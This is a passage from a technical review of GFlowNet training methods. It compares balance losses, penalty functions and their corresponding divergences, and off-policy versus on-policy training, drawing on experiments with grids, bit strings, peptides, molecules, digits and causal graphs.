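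| Probability of a first 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Probability of a second 0 after it | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Probability of 00 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Estimated flow after a first 0 | 5.5 | not used |
| Estimated total Z′ | 51 | 279 |

Detailed balance does not correct the first choice on this update, because the wrong flow estimate makes that step appear balanced. But it raises the estimate from 1 to 5.5, so the next draw that begins with 0 will have a first-step error of −1.7 and start to correct the first choice. In a longer trajectory, corrections may have to propagate back one step at a time.

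Trajectory balance corrects the first choice immediately, but it also pushes Z′ far past its correct value of 100. If the next draw is 01, its error is +4.4, and the update makes a first 0 less likely again. Subtrajectory balance is a compromise. At λ = 0.9, it gives the first choice 31% of the gradient that trajectory balance would.

Training on the sampler's own draws would produce roughly the flow estimate of 1. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) analyses flows that balance on average for a fixed forward policy. At each partial explanation, the fitted log flow equals the log of the true flow minus the reverse KL between how the sampler continues from that point and how it should continue. In the example, the true flow after a first 0 is 50, but a sampler that follows it with a second 0 only 1% of the time has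 a reverse KL of 3.82 there, which reduces the fitted flow to 1.1. The estimate is too low because the sampler rarely draws 00, and the low estimate makes it seem correct to draw 00 rarely.

### Whether shorter pieces reduce mode-seeking

When the sampler trains on its own draws, computing the loss on a shorter piece of the trajectory can change the average gradient for a step. Trajectory balance multiplies the gradient of the step's log-probability by twice the error of the whole trajectory. The errors of earlier steps add noise but average out, like a baseline. The errors of later steps do not average out in general, and detailed balance omits them, which biases its gradient relative to that of trajectory balance.

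If the flows have the values given in Niu and colleagues' theorem, the later errors average to zero and the bias disappears. Detailed balance then has the same expected gradient for the forward policy as trajectory balance, which is twice the gradient of the reverse KL. Flow estimates that fit the current sampler perfectly therefore reduce the noise without changing the mode-seeking gradient.

Knowing the true flows would change the gradient, but it would still be small for choices the sampler rarely makes. For the sampler that chooses a first 0 with probability 0.02, the expected gradient for that choice is −0.15 under detailed balance with true flows and −0.10 under trajectory balance. If that probability falls to 0.0002, even the gradient with true flows shrinks to −0.003.

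Trajectory balance's advantage in the worked update is also smaller than it looks. The expected gradient for a first 0 was zero under detailed balance and only −0.004 under trajectory balance, and almost all of that −0.004 came from one very large update every 5,100 draws.

*GFlowNets and variational inference* relates detailed balance and subtrajectory balance to nested variational inference, which fits a separate pair of distributions at each stage of construction. In the first distribution, a partial explanation is drawn in proportion to its estimated flow, followed by a forward step. In the second, the result of a step is drawn in proportion to its estimated flow, followed by a backward step. If the training steps come from the first distribution, the expected detailed balance gradient for the forward policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL between the two. The same holds for subtrajectory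 balance on longer segments.

In the example with the wrong flow, both first-stage distributions assign probability 1/51 to a first 0 and 50/51 to a first 1. The divergence between them is therefore zero, even though the correct probabilities are 1/2 each.

*Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result using cuts, which are sets of steps or segments that together intercept every trajectory. All the steps from one stage to the next form a cut, and so do all the segments between two given stages. Detailed balance gives equal weight to the cuts between neighbouring stages, subtrajectory balance weights longer cuts according to λ, and trajectory balance has a single cut of all complete trajectories. With a squared error, the gradient for the forward policy is that of a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each cut.

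Both results assume that segments start from partial explanations in proportion to their estimated flows. During training, however, the sampler's own draws determine where segments start. Suppose the estimated flows correctly assign half the total to a first 0, but the sampler chooses 0 only 2% of the time. The theory then requires half of the second steps to start from 0, but only 2% do. Hu and colleagues therefore mark the match for subtrajectory balance as approximate.

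The length of the trajectory pieces affects the noise and speed of training, but it does not turn a mode-seeking objective into a mass-covering one. It can still affect which modes a sampler finds in a limited run, because a sampler that learns faster or more steadily visits different parts of the space.

### What Madan and colleagues found

Madan and colleagues measured the gradient noise directly on an 8 × 8 grid. At intervals during training, they drew 1,024 trajectories and compared the gradient direction from batches of 64 with the direction from the full set. Detailed balance gave the most consistent directions and trajectory balance the least consistent. They then compared the small-batch gradients of all three losses with the full-set trajectory balance gradient. Midway through training, small-batch gradients from subtrajectory balance at λ = 0.8 were closer to it than those from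 trajectory balance.

The benefit remained when exact flows calculated from the forward policy replaced the learned ones, so errors in the learned flows were probably not important on this small grid. But the gradient used as the standard in this test is, on average, the gradient of the reverse KL, so the test supports the claim about noise but gives no evidence of broader coverage.

Subtrajectory balance did improve coverage on larger grids. The team lowered the score between the modes to 0.0001 and trained for a million trajectories. On two-dimensional grids larger than 8 × 8, trajectory balance failed to find all the modes, while subtrajectory balance at λ = 0.9 continued to do well. More exploratory trajectories helped trajectory balance, but it still missed modes. Subtrajectory balance also performed well when the team used only segments of up to four steps.

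Faster learning may explain this, since samplers trained with subtrajectory balance visited more distinct cells. The initial flow estimates are another possible cause. An untrained network typically outputs a log flow near zero, so its flow is near 1, which is 10,000 times the score of an ordinary cell. Unvisited regions would then seem promising until the sampler explored them. Madan and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

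They also reused the antimicrobial peptide task from the earlier trajectory balance experiment and added a task in which a network scored proteins of 237 amino acids for fluorescence. The table gives the average score of each method's best 100 sequences and the average number of edits between pairs of them.

| Loss | Peptide score | Edits between peptides | Protein score | Edits between proteins |
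|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.96 | 42.2 | 1.18 | 204.4 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.90 | 31.4 | 0.76 | 204.3 |
| Flow matching or detailed balance | 0.78 | 12.6 | 0.30 | 190.2 |

Single-step losses did worst on both tasks, which is consistent with the idea that they pass credit back slowly. The best λ varied by task. It was 0.99 for proteins, 1 for molecules, and 1.9 for peptides, which makes the loss very close to trajectory balance. On molecules, subtrajectory balance was also less sensitive to the learning rate.

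Tuning may account for some of the peptide result. In Whitammer and colleagues' earlier experiment, trajectory balance scored 0.85, with 18.4 edits between peptides. Madan and colleagues kept the metrics and architecture but retuned the learning rates, and trajectory balance then scored 0.90, with 31.4 edits. That gain in variety is larger than the gain from switching to subtrajectory balance.

The protein scores are weak evidence of real fluorescence because the scoring network was trained on variants of one natural protein. If two sequences are 204 edits apart, at least one must be 102 or more edits from that protein. Neither task tested whether the samplers got the proportions right.

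### Replacing or improving the flow estimate

Sometimes the network does not need to estimate flows separately. When a sampler builds a causal graph by adding one arrow at a time, every graph along the way is itself a valid explanation, so the sampler can stop at any point. The flow through a graph G times the probability of stopping there must equal R(G), which gives F(G) = R(G)/P_F(stop | G). Substituting this into detailed balance gives the modified condition that Deleu and colleagues introduced in 2022:

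R(G) P_F(G′ | G) P_F(stop | G′) = R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P_F(stop | G).

In *GFlowNets and variational inference*, this loss was about as accurate as trajectory balance when both trained on stored exploratory trajectories.

The stopping probability can still hide a mode. Suppose G has a score of 1 and the sampler stops there 90% of the time. The implied flow through G is 1.11, which leaves only 0.11 for the larger graphs beyond it. If those graphs should receive a flow of 49, the correct stopping probability is 0.02, but the sampler has to reach them to learn this.

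Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, use scores for unfinished objects to give earlier feedback. They write the flow as F(s) = R(s) F̃(s), where R(s) is the score of the partial object and the network learns only F̃(s), the forward-looking flow. The balance condition for a step becomes

F̃(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F̃(s′) P_B(s | s′) R(s′)/R(s).

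A step that doubles the partial score affects the loss immediately, before the final score has passed back through the flows. The target does not change, because any solution also satisfies ordinary detailed balance.

Pan and colleagues first tested this on a task of building sets, where each element adds a fixed amount to the log score. Forward-looking flows found high-scoring sets faster than detailed, trajectory or subtrajectory balance, and the advantage grew with the size of the set. When they were used to generate molecules, the best 100 scored higher and were more varied, and log probability correlated more strongly with log score. Hu and colleagues found all the modes of a bit-sequence task more reliably with losses on shorter segments than with trajectory balance, but the shorter-segment losses also used forward-looking flows, so segment length may not be the reason.

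Training on incomplete sets alone worked almost as well as training on complete ones. The proof does not cover this case, since it requires zero loss on every step, including the last. Without the last steps, many policies satisfy the remaining conditions, and the network must infer the value of later steps from earlier ones. This is easy for sets because an element contributes the same amount whenever the sampler adds it. A partial score would not help in the example with 00 and 11, because the value of the first part depends on whether the second part matches it.

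*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* identifies a credit assignment problem that shorter segments cannot solve. Suppose a sampler builds strings by adding letters at either end, and CAT scores highly because it contains CA. The sampler may reach CAT through T and AT without ever visiting CA. An update on that trajectory then credits AT, as does an update on any of its segments, whatever the value of λ. A string of k letters has 2^(k−1) such routes, so the sampler can easily miss the informative ones. The paper proposes guided trajectory balance, which trains the sampler to prefer routes through the parts that explain the score. Combined with replay of high-scoring examples and a different network design, this made training up to ten times more efficient, though guided trajectory balance may account for only part of that gain.

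Subtrajectory balance trains the flow estimates and the policy with one loss, so an update can reduce an error by changing either. Niu and colleagues instead train the two separately. They freeze the forward policy while fitting the flows on segments, then use those flows as a baseline to estimate the reverse KL gradient. On a 256 × 256 grid, their method ended closer to the target than subtrajectory balance did, and it converged faster and more steadily than the same approach with a standard temporal difference estimate.

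Niu and colleagues also sampled Bayesian networks with ten variables, a space of about 4 × 10^18 graphs. The best 100 graphs from their method scored higher on average than the best 100 from subtrajectory balance, with similar variety. Only the two methods that follow the reverse KL gradient did well on an estimate of the distance to the target. In these comparisons, subtrajectory balance used some random exploration, while the main version of Niu and colleagues' method trained only on its own samples. A mode-seeking objective with good flow estimates can therefore fit a target well if the sampler already reaches the important modes. When they added a local search for high-scoring graphs to a variant that can learn from trajectories it did not sample itself, the average score rose further, but variety fell.

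## Changing the penalty on balance errors

Trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance measure errors over different stretches of a trajectory, but all three square the error. Any other strictly convex penalty with its minimum at zero error has the same perfect solution, in which every error vanishes. While the sampler is still imperfect, the penalty determines how strongly training reacts to errors of each size and sign. Hu and colleagues proved that when a sampler trains on its own trajectories, each penalty has the gradient of a particular divergence. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive the same correspondence and also apply it to diffusion and language models. Squaring the error gives reverse KL, and a different penalty gives forward KL without any samples from the target.

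### From a penalty to a divergence

The result covers f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average over the target of f(u), where u is the sampler's probability divided by the target's and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is reverse KL when f(u) = u log u and forward KL when f(u) = −log u.

Let e be the balance error of a trajectory, ℓ(e) the penalty and ℓ′(e) its slope. As before, g(τ) is the gradient of log P_F(τ). The chain rule makes the penalty's gradient ℓ′(e) g(τ) on each trajectory. If Z′ is correct, the ratio u for a trajectory is exp(e). A change in the parameters changes u at the rate u g(τ), so the gradient of the divergence is the target's average of f′(u) u g(τ). Multiplying by u turns an average over the target into an average over the sampler, which leaves the sampler's average of f′(u) g(τ). The two gradients therefore agree if

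ℓ′(e) = f′(exp(e)) − f′(1).

Subtracting f′(1) makes the penalty's slope zero at zero error. It does not affect the average gradient, because g(τ) averages to zero over the sampler's own trajectories. For f(u) = u log u, the slope is log u = e, so the penalty is half the squared error. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so the slope is 1 − exp(−e), and integrating it gives the penalty e + exp(−e) − 1.

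This last penalty matches forward KL only in its gradient. When Z′ is correct, its average over the sampler's own trajectories equals the reverse KL, because exp(−e) averages to one and leaves only the average of e. A designer who watches the training loss therefore sees reverse KL while the network follows the gradient of forward KL. In the running example, when the probability of 00 drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the rest goes to 11, forward KL rises from 1.57 to 3.82, but the average penalty rises only from 0.62 to 0.68.

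Z′ also matters more than it did with squared error, where a wrong value only added noise. Under the forward KL penalty, a wrong Z′ multiplies the average gradient by Z/Z′. If Z is 100 and training starts with Z′ at 1, the first updates are on average 100 times too large.

The correspondence between penalties and f-divergences applies to the forward policy. Fawkes and Hartford say that the gradient for a learned backward policy is generally not the gradient of any valid f-divergence, as happens with squared error. The forward KL penalty is an exception because its terms in exp(−e) cancel when summed over all the routes to an explanation, leaving the gradient of reverse KL. The forward policy therefore follows forward KL and the backward policy follows reverse KL, the same pair of objectives as in wake-sleep.

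### The alpha penalties

A single number, α, can move the penalty from mass-covering to mode-seeking. The α-divergence penalty is

ℓ(e) = (exp((α − 1)e) − 1)/(α − 1)² − e/(α − 1),

and its slope is (exp((α − 1)e) − 1)/(α − 1). As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes half the squared error, so α = 1 is reverse KL. Forward KL is α = 0. Halfway between them, α = 0.5 gives the squared Hellinger distance, and α = 2 gives the Pearson χ² divergence, which is more mode-seeking than reverse KL. Hu and colleagues number α in the opposite direction, so what follows uses Fawkes and Hartford's numbering throughout.

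The sampler with probability 0.97 on 11 and 0.01 on each other explanation produces 00 only 1/49 as often as it should, which gives 00 a balance error of log(0.01/0.49), or −3.89. The table shows how each penalty responds to this error and how it would respond to an explanation produced 49 times too often. The expected gradient is the average effect on the logit of 00, and it also depends on how often the sampler draws 00.

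| Penalty | Slope, 49 times too rare | Slope, 49 times too frequent | Expected gradient, 00 at 0.01 | Expected gradient, 00 at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α = 0) | −48 | 0.98 | −0.48 | −0.49 |
| Hellinger (α = 0.5) | −12 | 1.7 | −0.12 | −0.014 |
| Squared error (α = 1) | −3.9 | 3.9 | −0.045 | −0.0009 |
| Pearson χ² (α = 2) | −0.98 | 48 | −0.019 | −0.0002 |

Squared error penalizes the two mistakes equally, and it is mode-seeking only because the sampler rarely draws the explanations it neglects. A lower α compensates by producing a larger gradient when a neglected explanation is drawn. For α between 0 and 1, the expected gradient for a nearly lost mode shrinks roughly as the mode's probability raised to the power α. If that probability falls a hundredfold, the gradient is unchanged at α = 0 and shrinks about tenfold at α = 0.5.

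The forward KL penalty is much older than GFlowNets. The documentation for *gfn.gflownet.losses* in torchgfn, an open-source library for training GFlowNets, traces it to work in Bayesian decision theory by Varian in 1975 and Zellner in 1986. It is called Linex there, short for linear-exponential, because it grows linearly for errors of one sign and exponentially for errors of the other. Hu and colleagues' Linex(1) is the forward KL penalty, and their Linex(1/2) is the Hellinger penalty. torchgfn now offers both, but squared error remains the default.

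### Why the stronger signal is harder to train on

When 00 has probability 0.0001, its slope under forward KL is −4,899, compared with −8.5 under squared error. The average gradient is correct, but as with importance weights, nearly all of it comes from a very large update that occurs about once every hundred batches of 100 draws.

Such an update can especially distort Z′. If the sampler has not drawn 00 for a long time, Z′ will have settled near 51, the total score of the other explanations. One 00 in a batch of 100 then gives log Z′ a gradient of about −96. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, log Z′ jumps by 9.6, when the correct change is 0.67. Hu and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. This limits the jump, but a single very large gradient also shrinks the steps that follow it.

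A baseline like the one da Silva and colleagues use would reduce some of the noise but cannot remove this part, because subtracting the same number from every slope does not change the gap between −4,899 for 00 and 0.5 for 11.

Fawkes and Hartford propose estimating log Z separately for each batch, as the value that minimizes the average penalty. The slopes within a batch then add up to zero. For forward KL, no slope in a batch of B draws can be below −(B − 1), so the slope for 00 in the batch of 100 is about −98 instead of −4,899. This is the importance weighting that other forward KL methods use, and it has the same drawback, because the gradient for 00 is only about −0.01 when averaged over many batches.

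Exponential penalties cause a different problem when the target contains a large exponential. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, scores can differ by a factor of exp(200), which is enough to cause numerical overflow. Clipping everything above exp(20) would make all rewards above 0.1 look the same. Fawkes and Hartford instead multiply the error by β before applying the penalty, then divide the result by β.

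This tempering keeps the numbers manageable but gives up much of the mass-covering signal. The paper's formulas imply that tempering an α penalty is equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to using a penalty with α′ = 1 − β(1 − α). Tempered forward KL at β = 0.005 therefore has α′ = 0.995, which makes it almost squared error. For 00 at probability 0.0001, its slope is −8.7, compared with −8.5 for squared error on the same scale. The two penalties differ substantially only for errors in the hundreds, which can occur when β is this small.

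All these penalties remain valid for trajectories from another source, provided that the source can produce every trajectory, but they no longer correspond to the divergences they are named after. If the training trajectories came from the target, half of them would end at 00. For the sampler that gives 00 a probability of 0.01, a penalty of half the squared error would then give the logit of 00 a gradient of −1.9, far stronger than the −0.48 of exact forward KL. The forward KL penalty would be even more excessive, at −23, because its steepness compensates for scarce examples and here they are plentiful.

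### Zero-forcing and zero-avoiding penalties

Hu and colleagues sort penalties by the sampler that minimizes them when the network cannot match the target. A penalty is zero-forcing if that sampler never produces an explanation with a score of zero. It is zero-avoiding if the sampler gives some probability to every explanation with a positive score. The first property holds when the corresponding divergence is infinite for a sampler that produces something the target rules out, and the second when it is infinite for a sampler that leaves something out. Their four main penalties fill the four combinations:

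| | Zero-avoiding | Not zero-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-forcing | Shifted-Cosh | Squared error |
| Not zero-forcing | Linex(1), forward KL | Linex(1/2), Hellinger |

Shifted-Cosh is exp(e) + exp(−e) − 2, the sum of the forward KL and Pearson penalties. It grows exponentially for errors of either sign.

Suppose 01 and 10 now score zero. The sampler that chooses its two parts independently can avoid them only by always returning 00 or always returning 11, so a zero-forcing penalty makes it drop a mode. A zero-avoiding penalty makes it keep both modes, so it also produces 01 and 10. Shifted-Cosh is both zero-forcing and zero-avoiding, and no independent sampler can meet both requirements, so the divergence is infinite for every such sampler.

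In practice these definitions rarely apply literally. Balance errors contain log R(x), so every score must be positive, and a network that turns logits into probabilities gives every available step some chance. Every such sampler therefore meets both conditions automatically. The slopes are more informative because they also distinguish between penalties that share the same two properties. Squared error does penalize missing modes, although the signal fades as the sampler stops drawing them, so the torchgfn documentation overstates the problem when it says there is no penalty.

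### Grids

Hu and colleagues first compared the penalties on two grids with 20 positions along each dimension. The four-dimensional grid has 160,000 cells and 16 modes, and the five-dimensional grid has 3.2 million cells and 32 modes. Peak cells score 1 and ordinary cells 0.0001, but the cells around each peak score only 0.000001, so the sampler has to pass through cells that score lower than ordinary ones to find a mode. The sampler trained on 800,000 of its own trajectories with a learned backward policy, and the team repeated each run three times.

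In four dimensions, squared error converged most slowly, and in five it failed completely, while the other three penalties worked in most cases. Where all the penalties converged, their final errors were almost the same, as expected, because the objectives share a perfect solution.

Part of the difference may come from how each loss responds to trajectories that the sampler overproduces. If the sampler ends in a poor cell 1,000 times as often as it should, the slope of the penalty is 6.9 under squared error but just under 1 under forward KL. An update on a trajectory to that cell lowers the probability of all its steps, including any that also lead towards a distant mode. Squared error may therefore drive the sampler away from poor regions before it has crossed them.

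Fawkes and Hartford reused the 128 × 128 grid with four modes on which an earlier team had compared trajectory balance with KL-based methods. Samplers trained with the forward KL and Hellinger penalties found all four modes and fitted the distribution faster than those trained with squared error. With the Pearson penalty, the sampler stayed at the first mode it found. The pattern was similar when samplers were trained only on their own trajectories.

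The version of forward KL in the earlier comparison fitted the modes unevenly, but it normalized importance weights within each batch. The new penalty uses a learned Z′ that carries information from one batch to the next, and it needs no importance weights for exploratory trajectories. Either difference could explain why the new penalty gives a better fit.

### Bit sequences

The most detailed comparison uses 120-bit strings. The sampler builds each string by filling 15 empty slots, in any order, with eight-bit words. A string's score falls exponentially with its distance from the nearest of 60 target strings. A target counts as found once the sampler has produced a string that differs from it in at most 30 bits. Hu and colleagues ran each combination of penalty and balance condition five times for up to 250,000 steps.

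The table gives the number of runs that found all 60 targets and, in brackets, their median number of steps in thousands. The second column shows each penalty's slope for an explanation that the sampler produces 49 times too rarely. To make the slopes comparable, each penalty is scaled to match half the squared error near zero. Total variation cannot be scaled this way because its slope has the same size for every error.

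| Penalty | Slope | Trajectory balance | Detailed balance | Subtrajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward χ² (α = −1) | −1,200 | 5 of 5 (80.3) | 5 of 5 (8.1) | 5 of 5 (10.2) |
| Forward KL, Linex(1) | −48 | 5 of 5 (98.0) | 5 of 5 (10.8) | 5 of 5 (20.3) |
| Symmetric KL | −26 | 4 of 5 (122.2) | 5 of 5 (13.7) | 5 of 5 (27.5) |
| Shifted-Cosh | −24 | 4 of 5 (92.2) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (90.0) |
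| Hellinger, Linex(1/2) | −12 | 5 of 5 (111.2) | 5 of 5 (11.7) | 5 of 5 (55.9) |
| Jensen–Shannon | −6.4 | 4 of 5 (162.2) | 5 of 5 (12.8) | 3 of 5 (165.2) |
| Squared error | −3.9 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 (13.4) | 4 of 5 (50.6) |
| Reverse χ² (Pearson) | −0.98 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total variation | constant | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 (47.1) | 2 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to say much about any single cell, but except for Shifted-Cosh and total variation, penalties with steeper slopes for neglected explanations nearly always succeeded more often. Reverse χ² never found all the targets, squared error found them all in 10 of its 15 runs, and the three penalties with α at or below 0.5 found them all in every run. Squared error seemed to find new targets fastest at first, then slowed and fell behind.

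Hu and colleagues conclude that penalties with the same zero-forcing and zero-avoiding properties behave alike, but their table only partly supports this. Symmetric KL and Shifted-Cosh have both properties, yet with detailed balance Symmetric KL succeeded in every run and Shifted-Cosh in none. Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and total variation have neither property, and they succeeded in 15, 12 and 8 runs. Shifted-Cosh and reverse χ², the other penalty that failed with detailed balance, both grow exponentially for explanations the sampler produces too often. The torchgfn documentation recommends Shifted-Cosh as generally better than squared error at covering modes, but doesn't mention its failure with detailed balance.

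The choice of balance condition mattered at least as much as the choice of penalty. With squared error, moving from trajectory balance to detailed balance raised the number of successful runs from one to five. The median was 13,400 steps, compared with 80,300 for the best result with trajectory balance under any penalty. Some of that gain may come from the forward-looking flows that only the shorter-segment losses used. A new penalty helps less when such early feedback is already available. With detailed balance, forward KL reached all the targets only about a fifth sooner than squared error.

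A run counts as successful even if the sampler finds a target and later loses it, so Hu and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the strings' scores and their probabilities under the sampler. With trajectory balance, the correlation was 0.81 for squared error and 0.74 for forward KL. That average excludes runs in which the sampler collapsed onto a small share of the modes, where the correlation was extremely low. Someone starting a single training run can't rule out such a collapse, so the comparison makes squared error look better than it is.

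Detailed balance gives a fairer comparison, because both penalties found every target in all five runs. Squared error still had the higher correlation, 0.79 to 0.75, which suggests that forward KL's wider coverage reduces precision. But with detailed balance, Shifted-Cosh had the highest correlation, 0.82, despite never finding all the targets, so a sampler can rank explanations well and still miss some modes.

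### Molecules and handwritten digits

Hu and colleagues trained samplers to propose molecules that bind to an enzyme, each with probability proportional to the fourth power of its predicted score. Squared error and Shifted-Cosh produced molecules with a higher average score than the two Linex penalties did, but the molecules were more similar to one another. The pattern was less clear among the best 50 to 1,000 molecules, where Linex(1/2) was the most dependable choice.

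Fawkes and Hartford used SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that builds only molecules that chemists could synthesize, to propose candidates for three protein targets. Training was stable only for α close to 1, so they compared α = 0.75 and α = 1.2 with ordinary trajectory balance. These values change the penalty only modestly. For an explanation sampled 49 times too rarely, the penalty's slope is −6.6 at α = 0.75 and −2.7 at α = 1.2, compared with −3.9 for squared error. Even so, α = 0.75 gave more diverse molecules than trajectory balance, and with α = 1.2 the sampler collapsed to a few high-scoring molecules.

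They then raised α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training so that the sampler would spread out first and concentrate later. This schedule produced a larger share of high-scoring molecules than trajectory balance in five of six comparisons across proteins and score exponents. It also increased diversity in a range of settings.

This result is useful to a chemist, but it does not show that the sampler was closer to its target. Every value of α has the same perfect solution, so the schedule would make no difference if training were complete. The extra high-scoring molecules may mean that the sampler trained with trajectory balance had not yet reached the target's average score, or that the final phase pushed the sampler beyond it. Comparing the sampler's average score with the target's would show which explanation is right, but there are too many molecules to calculate the target's average directly.

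Their experiment with handwritten digits is a better test of proportions because the correct proportions are known. They tuned a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to draw only even digits or only odd ones. The score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed a digit of the right kind. A faithful sampler would return the five permitted digits about equally often.

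Trajectory balance learned to produce even digits but drew too many 0s and 6s. Fawkes and Hartford suggest that it favoured 0s because they are the easiest even digits to tell apart from odd ones. The Pearson penalty had the same fault. Training with forward KL or Hellinger gave more equal proportions of the even digits, and a schedule that changed α during training gave the best compromise between scoring well and staying close to the original model. The broader penalties moved the sampler towards the correct distribution here, which is stronger evidence for them than the greater variety among molecules.

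### A gentler way to favour neglected explanations

A penalty can be stronger for neglected explanations without growing exponentially. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) propose Negative Reinforce Dynamics, which adds a term to the trajectory balance update. The term applies only when the error is negative, meaning that the sampler takes a trajectory too rarely, and it raises that trajectory's probability in proportion to the squared error.

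Without the restriction to negative errors, the combined slope would be 2e − e² for errors of either sign. This slope is negative when e exceeds 2, so training would make an overproduced trajectory even more frequent. The paper shows that this version can settle at distributions that do not match the target. With the restriction, training on the sampler's own draws always converges to the target if the probability of every trajectory can be adjusted.

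Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe their mechanism as separate from the choice of loss. When the trajectories come from the sampler itself, however, the mechanism has the same effect on the forward policy as changing the penalty to e² for positive errors and e² + |e|³/3 for negative ones. This penalty is convex, so it too corresponds to an f-divergence. On the scale of the earlier table, its slope for 00 is −11 when 00 has probability 0.01, about the same as Hellinger's. At probability 0.0001 it is −45, compared with −138 for Hellinger and −4,899 for forward KL. Z′ and the backward policy still learn from ordinary squared error, so a rare draw cannot distort Z′ in the way described above.

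They tested the method on peptides of up to ten amino acids, counting the distinct sequences that a set of classifiers rated as very likely to be active. Over four runs, the geometric mean count was 111 for squared trajectory balance, 953 for Linex(1) and 11,637 for the new method. These counts measure discovery, not whether the sampler draws sequences in the right proportions. On four smaller tasks, the team could compute the target and estimate the sampler's distance from it. The new method had the lowest average error on each, ahead of squared error and Linex(1). The largest reported improvement over squared error was on a target shaped like two concentric rings, where the total variation distance fell from 0.639 to 0.110.

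## Choosing the trajectories to train on

A steeper penalty strengthens the correction for a neglected explanation, but only if that explanation is sampled during training. In the running example, the sampler gives 0.97 to 11 and 0.01 to each of the other explanations, although 00 should get 0.49. A batch of 64 draws from the sampler has a 0.99^64, or 53%, chance of omitting 00. If 10% of the draws instead come from a uniform distribution over the four explanations, the chance of drawing 00 rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.034, and the chance that a batch omits it falls to 11%.

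Training trajectories are drawn from a distribution called the behaviour policy. Training is on-policy if this distribution is the sampler being trained and off-policy otherwise.

### Why balance losses need no importance weights

A sampler that matches its target has a balance error of zero on every trajectory, so any weighted average of its squared errors is also zero. Conversely, if every trajectory has a positive weight, the average is zero only if every error is zero. The behaviour policy only sets these weights, so it can be any distribution with full support, meaning one that gives every trajectory some probability. Malkin and colleagues describe it as setting priorities among many objectives, one for each trajectory.

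Off-policy training with reverse KL has to multiply each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weights restore the on-policy gradient, which pulls the sampler only weakly toward missing modes. The next table shows the expected trajectory balance gradient for 00 as probability shifts from 00 to 11, with log Z′ at its best value.

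| Sampler's probability of 00 | Batches of 64 without 00, own draws | Batches of 64 without 00, 10% uniform | Gradient, own draws | Gradient, 10% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 11% | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 20% | −0.0018 | −0.45 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 20% | −0.00003 | −0.67 |

When some draws are uniform, the pull on 00 grows instead of fading, because 00 keeps appearing and its balance error keeps increasing. The same mixed draws don't help weighted reverse KL on average. When the sampler gives 00 a probability of 0.0001, 00 appears about 250 times as often in the mixed draws as in the sampler's own draws, but the importance weight divides the contribution of each appearance by 250.

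The weights also add noise, which grows with trajectory length. Suppose the sampler chooses between two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After 20 such steps, the weights are so uneven that 20,000 weighted trajectories give an estimate about as precise as one unweighted draw.

The choice of behaviour policy does affect the final result if the network cannot match its target. One example is the sampler that chooses its two parts independently. If it trains with trajectory balance on its own draws, it follows reverse KL and ends with a probability of about 0.95 on either 00 or 11. If it trains on uniform draws, the best fit gives each of the four explanations a probability of 0.25. The same loss can therefore produce a mode-seeking or a mass-covering compromise, depending on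 the training data.

### Causal graphs with a known posterior

Malkin and colleagues tested off-policy training on the task of inferring which variables directly influence which others, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. For each run, they generated a random causal graph with about as many arrows as variables, chose the strengths of the effects at random, and simulated 100 observations with linear effects and Gaussian noise. They chose that number of observations to give the posterior many modes. This kind of model has an exact formula for the probability of the data given a graph, averaged over the unknown effect strengths. Because all graphs had the same prior probability, they used this formula as the score.

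The sampler adds arrows one at a time without creating a cycle, and the fixed backward policy removes each arrow with equal probability. There are about 29,000 possible graphs on five variables, so the team could score every one and compute the exact posterior. They also computed the sampler's exact distribution by passing probability forward from the empty graph, so the comparison had no sampling error.

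On-policy training used batches of 256 graphs newly drawn from the sampler. Off-policy training took its batches from a replay buffer, which stores earlier trajectories. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the posterior, averaged over 20 runs. This divergence can be at most 0.69.

| Objective and data | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
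| Modified detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

With five variables, training on stored trajectories made trajectory balance about 500 times more accurate, but with reverse KL it produced a sampler that hardly overlapped with the posterior. Checking the probability of each individual arrow gave much the same ranking.

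This is strong evidence that balance losses can use off-policy data and that weighted reverse KL works poorly with it. It is weaker evidence about which data to use. A replay buffer keeps draws from early in training, when the sampler is still broad, and also lets training reuse them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of exploration from that of reuse. The space is also so small that about 114 batches contain as many draws as there are graphs, so a broad source soon covers nearly all of it.

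### Molecules and random exploration

In the molecule experiment, the sampler built molecules by joining blocks from a library. The score was a network's estimate of how strongly the molecule binds to an enzyme, raised to a power β. Malkin and colleagues compared trajectory balance and reverse KL, each on-policy and off-policy, at four values of β and four learning rates, with three runs for each of the 64 settings. In the off-policy versions, each step came from a mixture of the forward policy and a uniform choice, with a separate weight for stopping.

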